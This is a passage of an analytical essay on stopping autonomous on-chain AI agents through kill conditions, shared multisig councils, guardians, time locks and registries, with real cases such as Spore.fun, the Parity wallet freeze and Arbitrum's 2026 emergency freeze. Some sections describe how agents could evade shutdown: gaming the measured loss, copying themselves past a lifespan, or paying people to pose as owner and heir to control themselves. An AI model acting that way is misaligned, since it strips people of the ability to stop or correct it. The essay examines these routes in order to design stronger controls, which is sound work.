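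The delay protects users from a sudden shutdown. If the signer publicly announced that they would not renew, users would have time to withdraw their money. But a government could end the agent by arresting the signer, and a thief who stole the signing key could keep a harmful agent running. If the signer died or lost the key, the agent would stop even if nothing was wrong with it. Renewal could also become a habit, with the signer approving each period without checking what the agent has done. Sharing the job of renewing among several people would reduce some of these risks, but the rule would then depend on a group decision.

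### The Spore.fun rule

A threshold ends an agent when a measured quantity passes a set value. The clearest real example comes from Spore.fun, where a developer told Hu and colleagues that the server stops running an agent if its coin's market value "falls for two weeks". This differs from the $500,000 deadline that Hu and Rong report. Perhaps one rule applied to new agents and the other to established ones, or the two accounts may describe the same rule.

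The developer didn't define "falls", and the definition makes an enormous difference. Suppose a coin is equally likely to rise or fall each day. If the rule compares today's value with the value two weeks ago, a coin moving at random will fail about half the time. If the rule requires a fall on each of 14 days in a row, the chance for any given fortnight is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{14} = \frac{1}{16{,}384}.$$

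On the stricter definition, a supporter could also save the agent by buying enough coins to produce a rise on just one day.

On either definition, the rule tracks popularity rather than harm. Hu and Rong found that public excitement could matter more to an agent's early prospects than anything in its code. Speculators put large sums into the coins of the agents Adam and Eve almost as soon as they appeared. An agent could pass the test by lying to attract buyers, and a harmless one would fail if it bored its followers. The rule makes sense for an experiment in natural selection, and it removes agents that nobody cares about any more. But Hu and colleagues present it as a failsafe, and it would be a poor one against an agent that profited from doing harm.

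A hostile trader who owned a large share of an agent's coins might also be able to trigger the rule by selling them steadily over two weeks. The trader would probably lose money on the sales, but might recover it if they also held a rival agent's coin. The less a coin is traded, the cheaper this would be. Neither study reports such an attack, but the snipers who wiped out Spore.fun's first generation show that traders were willing to exploit the agents' rules for profit.

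Even an automatic rule might leave the developers able to end an agent, because they could use the same method if they held enough of the coin. If they could edit the rule, they could do it more directly by raising the required value above the coin's current price. Either ability would cast doubt on the claim that Spore.fun's makers could not end its agents. The developer described a server that stops running failed agents, although Phala advertises that they "self-destruct". Outsiders could rule out a hidden off-switch only if a remote attestation covered both the server's rule and the agent's code, and showed that nobody could change either.

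Designers can choose thresholds that track harm more closely. For example, Heron's contract could end the agent once it had lost 30% of its deposits. The contract would need prices to value Heron's tokens, so anyone able to distort those prices could trigger the rule. A general market crash would also trigger it, forcing Heron to sell when prices were low.

### When the owner dies

Some events leave no trace on a blockchain, so a contract can respond to them only if someone outside reports them. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* considers one such event, the death of an agent's owner. This speculative design is built around an invented Ethereum standard, ERC-42424, dated 20 February 2035 and published on an imitation of the official standards website. With help from language models, its designers developed the idea as a game in which one side wrote rules and the other attacked them.

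An agent can lose its owner when a person dies or loses the key, or when a DAO's members stop taking part. The invented standard requires every agent to have a human owner or a community in charge, and lets the owner name an heir. If the owner dies, the agent keeps trading while its ownership is settled. After proof of the death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If no heir comes forward, verified humans vote on a new owner. If too few people vote, the agent passes to a commons, a body that manages it for everyone.

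Part of this already exists in ERC-7878, a real proposal for Ethereum that lets people record a will for their tokens, appoint executors, and have the tokens passed on after their death is announced and a waiting period ends. The invented standard extends this to property that keeps acting while its ownership is in doubt.

If a deployer can write succession into an agent at launch, the deployer can also write in an ending, and proof of the owner's death could trigger either. The paper therefore dismisses the second option too quickly when it argues that infrastructure built to be unstoppable offers "no off switch to inherit". Inheritance makes more sense for a scholarship fund meant to outlive its founders, but ending is the more natural choice for a personal trading agent, especially since the paper leaves open what should happen to an agent that nobody will agree to inherit.

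The attacks in the game show how much depends on whoever reports the death. Thieves could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and then take the agent. People who control a dead owner's keys could hide the death and keep the profits. Worst of all, an heir to a valuable agent would have a reason to kill its owner. If the owner's death ended the agent and sent its money to a charity chosen at launch, a thief or murderer would have nothing to take, though a competitor might still gain from the agent's disappearance.

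The defenders in the game respond by requiring several independent witnesses, who forfeit money if they lie, and a waiting period in which the supposedly dead owner can prove they are alive. These measures help, but each brings back the kind of institution that blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary. In the final attack, an agent gains control of itself by paying people to pose as its owner and its heir. The paper also acknowledges that compliance would be voluntary, since a deployer could launch an agent that ignored the standard.

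### A report of misconduct

A contract could also shut down an agent when an outside reporter finds that the agent has done something wrong. This condition is closer to the real concern than a date or a coin price. But misconduct is harder to establish than death, because honest witnesses may disagree about what counts as wrongdoing.

The three attacks on proof of death have close equivalents here. A rival could pay for a false report against a sound agent, or a deployer could pay to suppress a true one. Someone could also get an agent stopped by tricking it into misbehaving. This may not be a failure of the rule, since an agent that strangers can talk into fraud perhaps should stop.

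A reputation system could determine whether an agent has met the condition for stopping. Hu and colleagues describe a proposal called "Know Your Agent", modelled on the checks that banks make on their customers. Agents would register an identity and receive a score based on their behaviour, and computing networks could restrict or cut off those with bad scores. If a network fixed the cut-off score in advance, it would work as a kill condition, and the people or programs that assigned the scores would decide which agents kept running.

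A deployer who didn't trust people with that decision could appoint a second language model as judge, to compare the agent's public record with a written definition of misconduct. Nobody could bribe the model, but anyone with a copy of it could search for wording that made it condemn a sound agent or clear a bad one. If the judge and the agent used the same underlying model, they might also make the same mistakes, such as classifying a fraud as honest marketing.

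A condition of this type gives the reporter the power to stop the agent. That may be an improvement if the reporter is more trustworthy than the deployer and has no access to the money. But users should judge it like any other arrangement in which someone holds an off-switch.

### Ending the wrong agents

A small chance of error adds up when a rule applies month after month. Suppose that each month a sound agent has a 2% chance of setting off its kill condition by accident. The chance that this happens within a year is

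$$1 - 0.98^{12} \approx 21.5\%,$$

so the rule would end about one sound agent in five.

Suppose also that each month a sound agent has a 1% chance of turning harmful and staying that way. Its chance of turning harmful within a year is

$$1 - 0.99^{12} \approx 11.4\%.$$

An earlier expiry date lowers this figure even if nobody detects the harm. It also limits how long a harmful agent can run. The month in which an agent turns harmful counts as a harmful month in the table. The figures in the last column apply if someone replaces each expired agent with a new one that is sound at the start.

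| Agent expires after | Chance it has turned harmful by then | Average harmful months per agent | Average harmful months over a year, with replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.0% | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 6 months | 5.9% | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| 12 months | 11.4% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Replacing the agent every six months almost halves the harm over a year. The gain depends on the replacement being sound, since relaunching an agent with the same fault or the same poisoned memory would not reduce the harm. More frequent replacement costs more, and users have to move their money each time, but this also gives them a regular chance to decide whether they still want the agent.

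The value of a trigger that stops one sound agent in five depends on how many harmful agents it also stops. Suppose it stops every harmful agent at the end of the month in which the agent becomes harmful. Over a year, the average agent would have about 10.1 sound months and 0.1 harmful ones, compared with 11.2 and 0.75 without the trigger. The trigger would be worthwhile if a harmful month did more than about 1.7 times as much damage as a sound month did good.

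But if the trigger is no more likely to stop a harmful agent than a sound one, it works like an expiry date chosen at random. A rule based on a coin's popularity could be that bad, or worse if harmful agents were better at attracting buyers.

### What a fixed rule misses

A threshold or a definition of misconduct covers only the harms that somebody thought to describe. If Heron has to stop after losing 30% of its deposits, it can promote worthless tokens indefinitely as long as doing so makes money. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* relates this to research that treats an AI system's instructions as an incomplete contract. No set of instructions covers every situation, so an ordinary agent relies on its owner to notice and correct problems, but an unstoppable agent has nobody to do this. An expiry date at least limits how long an unforeseen harm can last, so it is worth including alongside any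 narrower rule.

An agent may also have reason to avoid meeting the condition that would stop it, because it will usually achieve less if it stops, whatever its goal. If it can influence the quantity that the rule measures, it may improve the measurement without fixing the problem. For example, an agent that has to stop after a certain loss might put off selling a bad investment if the contract counted losses only at the time of sale.

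This could happen without the agents planning or fearing death, and Hu and Rong say the Spore.fun agents have no such fear. Over many generations, breeding only from the agents whose coins did well would favour any settings that kept agents from triggering the rule, whether or not those settings were good for anyone else. Spore.fun's five generations were too few to show this.

A stopping condition that the agent cannot affect, such as a date in a contract, is safer than one based on the agent's performance. The weakest condition would rely on the agent's own account of what it had done.

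An agent can also get around a time limit by copying itself. Suppose an agent expires 12 months after it starts, but launches a copy of itself every six months. Each copy obeys the rule, yet there is always one running. Designers could prevent this by setting a calendar date on which every copy expires, instead of a lifespan that restarts with each copy. Automaton's copies already inherit its three laws, so passing on a rule is feasible.

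Guaranteeing that every copy keeps the rule is harder. An agent that can edit its own code might remove the rule, as might a stranger who copies the published program. But a contract can enforce the rule on the money it holds. If Heron's deposits sit in a contract that pays nothing to any agent after 31 December, an altered copy cannot spend them after that date. It would have to find new users, who could see that the expiry date was gone.

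### A kill function that froze other people's money

A kill condition can cause harm if its designers overlook what depends on the thing it ends. In November 2017, an Ethereum user destroyed a shared contract from Parity Technologies, a maker of multisig wallets, and froze about 514,000 ether belonging to other people. Each wallet held its owners' money but relied on that contract, called a library, for the instructions to move it.

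The library had an unnecessary self-destruct function. Sophos says Parity had adapted the library from ordinary wallet code, where the function was used to retire a wallet. Nobody had registered as the library's owner. The law firm Proskauer, summarising Parity's own report, says a user called devops199 became the owner by being the first to run the library's set-up function, and then triggered the self-destruct.

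The ether was still in the wallets, but the instructions for moving it were gone. CoinDesk (2017) reported that the accident affected more than 500 wallets and that Parity could not say when the money would be released. The cryptocurrency researcher Patrick McCorry told Fortune (2017) that reactivating the contract would require a "hard fork", a change to Ethereum's rules that the people running the network would have to adopt together. Developers proposed several ways to do this, but the community did not agree on any, and the money stayed frozen.

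Devops199 claimed to be a beginner who had destroyed the library by accident. Kosta Popov, whose company Cappasity had about $1 million in a frozen wallet, believed it was deliberate. Either way, the design had let a stranger shut down a system that held other people's money. For Heron, a kill condition would need to return deposits before disabling anything users need to withdraw them, and nobody should be able to trigger it except as the published rule allows.

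The accident also shows how easily people miss a flaw in this sort of code. Parity released the library in July 2017, a day after hackers exploited an earlier version to steal $32 million. In August, a user publicly recommended running the set-up function, which would have prevented the accident, but Parity did not do so, although it had three months to act. The developer of a sealed agent who received such a warning after launch might be unable to act on it.

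### Proving that an agent will not restart

A change to the rules of the platform an agent runs on can change what its kill condition does. For years, an Ethereum contract could delete its own code. In *EIP-6049*, Entriken (2022) warned developers not to rely on this function because Ethereum might change it in a way that would break existing contracts. The change came with the Dencun upgrade in March 2024. A contract can now delete itself only within the transaction that created it, as rya-sge (2024) explains in *EIP-6780, selfdestruct, we won't miss you*.

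In every other case, the function sends the contract's ether to a chosen recipient but leaves its code and stored data in place, according to Dedaub's *An Impact Study on EIP-4758 & EIP-6780*, which the Ethereum Foundation commissioned. A contract written before 2024 to end an agent by deleting itself would therefore pay out its ether but still work. If someone sent it more ether, it could start acting again.

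The change can also trap money. In *EIP-6780*, a forum discussion of the proposal, one team said that most of its contracts' functions would stop working and that users' funds would be locked indefinitely. To keep its contracts decentralised, the team had made them impossible to upgrade, and it complained that changes like this would push developers towards contracts that someone controls. The rules may change again, as *EIP-8246* (Bylica, 2026) proposes removing the few remaining cases in which self-destruction can destroy ether.

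Even before the 2024 restriction, deletion was less final than it seemed. Some developers had found a way to destroy a contract and put different code at the same address, so users who had checked the original could end up dealing with something else. The restriction ended that practice. Proposals to rescue the Parity wallets raised a similar problem, because they would have let people put new code where a destroyed contract had been. Hacking Distributed (2017) objected that this would make it even harder to work out how contracts affect one another.

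A contract can instead permanently record that the agent has ended, then reject every instruction except users' withdrawals. This doesn't rely on deletion, and anyone can check the record. The record is only as permanent as the blockchain's rules, but changing those rules to revive one agent would take the agreement of the people who run the network.

Proving that the agent's program has stopped is much harder, as one of the developers interviewed by Hu and colleagues warned. Remote attestation can prove that an enclave is running a particular program, but it can't rule out that another enclave is running the same program or that someone has kept a copy of the agent's memory and keys.

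A key-management service could make such a copy less useful by releasing the wallet key only to enclaves that the agent's contract approves. Once the contract recorded that the agent had ended, the service would stop releasing the key, and the revived program could not spend the agent's old money. Users would have to trust that the service followed this rule and that no enclave had kept the key from an earlier release.

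These arrangements don't prevent anyone from starting the same published program with a new wallet. A kill condition can therefore give good evidence that an agent has lost control of particular funds, which may be all that Heron's depositors need. It protects people much less from an agent that publishes private records or copies itself, because a new copy could do the same damage without the old wallet.

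## Can the power to stop be shared instead of removed?

A kill condition responds only to events that somebody described before launch. A person with an off-switch can deal with surprises, but may take a bribe or be asleep when the agent fails. A multisig keeps human judgement but gives no single person the power to stop the agent. Heron's contract could name nine people and, once five of them sign, refuse further trades and return every deposit. The creator of a blockchain social app told Hu and colleagues about a similar arrangement, in which "a counselor or multisig group" approves an agent's upgrades and can freeze it.

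### Nine members, five signatures

Suppose each of the nine members is corrupt with probability $p = 0.1$, and one member's corruption makes nobody else's more likely. The chance that at least $k$ of them are corrupt is

$$\sum_{i=k}^{9}\binom{9}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{9-i}.$$

For $k = 5$ this is about 0.09%. A single holder of the switch has a 10% chance of being corrupt, so sharing the switch makes a wrongful stop far less likely.

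The council must also be able to stop the agent when it should. If each member is reachable in time with probability 0.7, fewer than the required five respond about 10% of the time, and a needed stop fails. A single holder would be unreachable 30% of the time, so the council is less likely to miss a needed stop, as well as less likely to make a wrongful one. Requiring more signatures makes wrongful stops less likely but failed stops more likely.

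| Signatures needed | Chance that enough members are corrupt to force a wrongful stop | Chance that too few respond to a needed stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.5% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 9.9% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 27% |
| 7 | 0.0003% | 54% |

The best threshold depends on which error does more harm. If emergencies and opportunities for abuse are equally common, three signatures are better than four only if a missed stop does more than about twice as much harm as a wrongful one. Five are better than four only if a wrongful stop does at least about ten times as much harm as a missed one. In the earlier deposit example, a wrongful stop cost the user a gain of 8 and a failure cost 100, so three signatures would suit Heron. An agent that republishes banned newspapers would need five or more, because its readers mainly fear a wrongful stop.

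These figures assume that corrupt members still sign when a stop is needed. If someone is paying them to keep a harmful agent running, each member signs with probability 0.63, and a five-signature stop fails about 21% of the time.

It is also optimistic to assume that council members fail independently. They tend to know one another, work in the same industry and use the same signing software. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a single cause, such as a flaw in that software, puts all nine under an attacker's control. The chance of a wrongful stop then rises from 0.09% to about 2%, and even requiring all nine signatures would not bring it below 2%. In the $50 million theft from Radiant Capital in 2024, malware on developers' computers displayed harmless transactions while sending malicious ones to their hardware wallets for signing. Members who live in one time zone also sleep at the same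 hours, so their absences can coincide. Choosing members from different countries and employers, with different software, may therefore help more than adding a tenth member similar to the others.

### An emergency council at work

Many DAOs already have such councils. Allen and colleagues describe them as multisigs with the power to overturn votes when members suspect fraud or a takeover. One of the most powerful councils belongs to Arbitrum One, a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and then settles them on Ethereum. The council has twelve members, and any nine can sign to change the network's core contracts immediately.

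In April 2026 an attacker stole about $292 million from the crypto service Kelp DAO. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) reports that on 21 April the council froze 30,766 ether, worth about $70 million, that the attacker held on Arbitrum One. Press reports date the freeze to 20 April.

The council did this in one indivisible operation. It altered the contract on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum, adding a function that could send a transaction as if another address had signed it. It used that function to move the ether from the attacker's address to one that only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance could unlock, then restored the original contract.

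The attacker still had the private key, but the key no longer controlled the money. The same method would work against an agent on Arbitrum whose key had never left its enclave. This council can take money and change code as well as halt activity, so it holds the powers that users would want to withhold from a deployer.

People who replied on the Arbitrum Foundation's forum mostly welcomed the rescue but disagreed about the precedent. One praised the council for acting within a narrow scope. Another, Robby Greenfield, called the ability to impersonate an address a general-purpose power that is not limited to recovering stolen money. Greenfield's argument is stronger, because although the council chose to act narrowly, its method depended on its unlimited right to change a core contract. Several people asked the council to publish the conditions under which it would act again.

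Under the same assumptions as before, nine of the twelve members would be corrupt in about one in six million cases. But if each member were reachable with probability 0.7, the council would fail to act about half the time. If each were reachable 95% of the time, the failure rate would fall to about 0.2%, so a high threshold works only if members are nearly always reachable.

The one-in-six-million figure also depends on the members judging independently. In April, other Arbitrum contributors prepared the transaction, and the members checked it before signing. Twelve reviewers would probably notice a crude fraud, but they might all miss a subtle one because they were examining the same document from the same people.

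### Votes take weeks

A DAO vote spreads the decision much more widely. The council let Arbitrum's DAO decide whether to release the frozen ether, and The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reported on 8 May that 90.96% of the votes were in favour. The money was to go to DeFi United, an initiative to limit the damage from the theft.

Even then, the ether could not move for at least another 35 days. Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO approves 70M ETH release despite court imposed restraining order* lists the remaining steps: a three-day delay before voting, 14 to 16 days of voting on the blockchain, an eight-day wait on Arbitrum, about a week to pass the result to Ethereum, and another three-day wait on Ethereum.

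That pace is reasonable for deciding who should receive recovered money, but too slow for halting an agent that is losing money by the minute. This delay is the main safety objection to votes. Algithami warns that attackers could drain a manipulated agent's wallet before any human could intervene. Greenfield gives the example of the lending service Aave. He says its voters could not change its risk settings quickly enough during the Kelp DAO incident, with about $8 billion exposed.

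Different voting rules don't solve this. Allen and colleagues describe conviction voting, in which a vote gains weight the longer its owner has held it. This rewards commitment but prevents a quick change of direction. Quadratic voting gives each holder votes equal to the square root of their tokens, which helps small holders. A person with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes. But if they secretly split the tokens among 100 wallets, each wallet gets 10 votes, for a total of 1,000. Delegating votes to representatives raises participation but concentrates power in the representatives.

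Courts can also intervene in decisions made by vote. On 1 May a New York court had barred the DAO from moving the frozen ether. The people who sought the order had won a judgment of more than $300 million against North Korea over a relative's death, and they claimed the ether because suspected North Korean hackers had briefly controlled it. According to ForkLog's *New York court bars Arbitrum from unfreezing 30000 stolen ETH*, the filing treats the DAO as the money's temporary owner and as a general partnership. Partners can be personally liable for a general partnership's debts, so people may hesitate to join a DAO that can stop an agent.

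### When a network overrides the code

Ethereum's users once overrode a contract that was supposed to be beyond anyone's control. In 2016, an investment fund called The DAO raised about one-seventh of all the ether in existence. Its terms made the code the final authority. On 17 June, an attacker exploited a flaw in that code and moved about 3.6 million ether into a separate contract, whose rules blocked withdrawals for several weeks.

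Developers used the time to write a change to Ethereum's rules. On 20 July most of the people running the network adopted the change, which moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim their money. This worked without a pause function or an administrator's key. Some people refused on principle to install the change and kept the original ledger running as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the ether.

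The rescue of The DAO weakens any claim that a contract on a blockchain is absolutely unstoppable, but it offers little practical protection against a bad agent. The rescue had wide support because so many people had invested in The DAO. Ethereum's users later failed to agree on a rescue for the owners of the frozen Parity wallets, and they would be even less likely to rewrite the rules over one agent with a modest wallet. Even if they did, a fork could take only the agent's money. Its program would keep running elsewhere, and it would still have its funds on any ledger whose users had refused the change.

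### Pausing first and deciding later

The 2016 rescue was possible because the attacker had to wait. A designer can create such a delay by appointing a guardian, a person or small team who can pause the agent immediately but cannot take its money or alter its code. The pause lapses after, say, 72 hours unless a larger council confirms it.

A corrupt guardian could then pause a properly working agent for only three days. The contract could prevent back-to-back pauses by requiring 30 days between them. The guardian could keep the agent idle for at most 3 days in every 33, or about 9% of the time. Users would have to be able to withdraw during pauses.

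The pause has to last as long as people need to confirm it. Arbitrum's council acted again in May 2026. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the foundation alerted members at 00:24 on 22 May, and they completed the repair at 18:50 on 24 May, more than 66 hours later. No funds were at risk, so they may have felt little urgency, but a 72-hour pause would have left them less than six hours to spare. If confirmation needed a DAO vote like the one over the frozen ether, the pause would lapse about a month too early.

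Designers also have to decide what happens if the council never answers. A newspaper agent should probably resume, because the greatest risk to its readers is the agent being wrongly silenced. Heron could remain paused, since its users can take their money and go elsewhere.

The power to repair an agent is harder to share safely, because anyone who can change its code can make it pay them. A time lock reduces the danger. Heron's developer could publish a proposed change that the contract would apply only after 14 days, so users who distrusted it could withdraw first. This works only if somebody reads the new code and warns the others, and nobody can skip the wait. Arbitrum's ordinary changes go through waiting periods, but its emergency council can bypass them. The council deliberately gave the attacker in April no warning, and an honest user in the same position would have got none either.

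A time lock protects only people who have something to withdraw. A follower who buys the tokens that Heron promotes has no deposit in the contract, so they gain nothing from two weeks' notice.

The lock can also be faulty. The repair in May fixed a flaw in the Ethereum contract that delays Arbitrum's approved changes. The flaw could have caused the bridge between the two networks to give up its right to submit proposals to that contract, which would presumably have blocked the DAO's decisions. The repair was simple because a council could bypass the lock, but that ability also makes the council dangerous.

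### Handing over control in stages

Andy Ayrey considered a gentler form of shared control for the chatbot Truth Terminal. Hu and colleagues report that he thought of setting up a charitable trust to hold its assets, with a board of trustees to guide its development and "help it mature".

ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* relays a post in which Ayrey said that he managed the chatbot's wallet and would transfer it to a trust or similar body. He said he would leave its holdings alone until there was a transparent way of governing it. Only his word bound him to this. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* reports that Ayrey privately sold the chatbot's holdings of another memecoin, on condition that they be "held responsibly". The sale suggests that he still decided what happened to its money. Trustees would have had a legal duty to follow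 the trust's stated purposes, and a court could have removed them for breaking it.

A board could loosen its control as the agent proved itself. One developer proposed to Hu and colleagues that human "counselors" veto unusual or high-risk actions. Counselors might at first approve every trade Heron makes, later review only the large ones, and eventually keep just the power to halt Heron. Know Your Agent, the scheme that scores agents on their behaviour, would similarly give more autonomy to agents with good records.

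A good record proves less than it seems to, however. If an agent fails on a share $f$ of its actions, the chance that it completes $n$ actions without failing is $(1-f)^n$. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the counselors need to see

$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{or} \quad n \ge 299$$

actions in a row without a failure. For a rate below 0.1%, they need about 3,000. Heron might make 299 trades in a week, but an agent that awards 20 scholarships a year would need 15 years.

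The record is also evidence only about the conditions in which the agent earned it. An agent that holds more money attracts more skilled attackers, and an attacker who has planted a false memory can wait to exploit it until the counselors have gone. Hu and colleagues describe how the identity standard ERC-8004 matches the checks on an agent to what is at stake. Customer feedback may be enough for ordering a pizza, while a medical diagnosis calls for stronger proof, such as collateral the agent's operator can lose or an attestation from an enclave. On that principle, Heron would have to qualify again each time its deposits grew tenfold.

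Greenfield asks what Arbitrum must achieve before its council gives up its powers, and what would replace them. Balancer's power to pause some of its pools expired before an attacker drained them, which shows why a council's powers should not end on a set date. Council members should therefore be able to take back control if an agent's record worsens, which means they can hand over their other powers but must always keep the power to halt it.

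### Limits from outside the agent

A council or guardian exists only if the deployer includes one, but networks and businesses can restrict even agents whose deployers gave up all control over them. Allen and colleagues suggest caps on spending and transaction rates, along with circuit breakers that suspend an agent's permissions when it spends unusually fast or departs from its declared behaviour. They compare circuit breakers to the trading halts that stock exchanges impose when prices swing sharply.

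Spending caps limit how much money can be lost while people decide whether to stop an agent. Suppose Heron can pay out no more than 2% of its remaining balance a day, apart from withdrawals by its users, and an attacker gains control of it. The attacker gets about 6% of the money if a council responds in three days, and about half if it takes 35 days. Without the cap, the attacker could take everything in one transaction. But a cap that low would also rule out most trading, so it suits a scholarship fund better than a trading agent. Spending caps also don't prevent an agent from causing harm by publishing.

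Circuit breakers have to distinguish an attack from unusual but legitimate activity. A market panic will trip breakers that are too sensitive and suspend every trading agent at once, while a patient thief can stay just below a limit that is too lax. An agent can also move to a network without breakers. Allen and colleagues treat it as an open question how anyone could reliably detect and shut down an unstoppable agent on decentralised infrastructure.

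Registries aim to make such a move costly. The most detailed plan comes from Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents*. They propose a worldwide registry called ETHOS, run by DAOs, which would sort agents into four levels of risk:

- unacceptable, such as agents for mass surveillance, which ETHOS would ban;
- high, such as agents for medical diagnosis or managing money, which would face audits and continuous monitoring;
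- moderate, such as customer service agents, which would have to disclose to users what they are and pass checks for bias;
- minimal, such as personal assistants, whose makers would certify them.

Under ETHOS, agents would carry their certificates as non-transferable tokens, panels of users would settle disputes, and insurance would be compulsory. Heron would be high-risk because it manages money. ETHOS is an untested concept, and a ban with "severe penalties" would have little effect on an agent whose deployer is anonymous. The registry would work only if hosts and exchanges turned away unregistered agents. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) builds on ETHOS in a system for businesses called NetX. Registration may be easier to enforce there, since a company can refuse to connect any agent that isn't on its list.

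Someone must also decide which agents deserve a certificate. Allen and colleagues observe that many ways of making reputation systems practical amount to setting up trusted authorities, which undermines the claim that users don't need to trust anyone. They describe an alternative in which a language model inside an enclave inspects an agent's private code and publishes a score tied to that code's fingerprint. Nobody yet knows how easily a dishonest developer could hide a back door in code that passes the inspection.

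The most ambitious plan is Dean Ball's, set out in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Every agent would have a permanent identifier, like an American's Social Security number. Businesses could use it to trace an agent to the person it worked for, or to recognise an agent that belonged to nobody. An agent that committed crimes would go on a blacklist, lose access to the lawful economy and have its assets frozen. Ball would also make it hard for ownerless agents to buy houses or operate heavy machinery. He wants people to remain free to speak anonymously.

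Ball leaves open whether an identifier should belong to a single running agent or to its model. A single agent could escape the blacklist by starting a copy with a new identifier. Blacklisting the whole model would prevent that, and Ball thinks it would give AI systems that design their successors a reason to make those successors well behaved. But if 10,000 agents run the same model and each has a 0.1% chance of committing a crime in a given year, at least one almost certainly will, and the other 9,999 could lose their livelihood for it. Ball accepts that the threshold for blacklisting a model would have to be much higher than one crime.

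Issuers can freeze an agent's stablecoins, but freezing its ether would take intervention by a body like Arbitrum's Security Council, or a fork like Ethereum's in 2016. Ball's plan therefore works best on networks that are less decentralised than advertised.

### Another body to capture

Purists object that each of these bodies gives governments and criminals a new target. The New York court reached Arbitrum's DAO within two weeks of the freeze. One person on the forum wrote that the authorities had apparently asked for the freeze. A registry would be a more valuable target, because whoever controlled it could shut a dissident's agent out of every business that consulted it. Ball admits he doesn't know who should build his system. He expects an effort led by the US government to fail, partly because Americans distrust federal identity schemes.

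How serious this is depends on what the body can do. Someone who captured Heron's guardian could interrupt Heron's trading for three days, while someone who captured nine members of Arbitrum's council could take the money of everyone on the network. The objection is therefore strong against a worldwide blacklist or a council with unlimited powers, but much weaker against a guardian who can only pause.

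An agent can also be subject to such a body through the network it runs on. An agent on Arbitrum, for example, is subject to the network's council even if its deployer didn't want one, so a purist deployer has to examine who has power over the network as well as who has power over the agent.

For the newspaper agent, even a three-day pause could matter if a government imposed it just before an election. Its deployer could do without a guardian and choose nine council members, with no more than four living in any one country. Under a five-signature rule, five members must sign to stop the agent, and a stop is blocked only if five refuse, so no government could do either by arresting only the members within its borders. Two governments working together might, so the deployer would have to choose the countries with that in mind.
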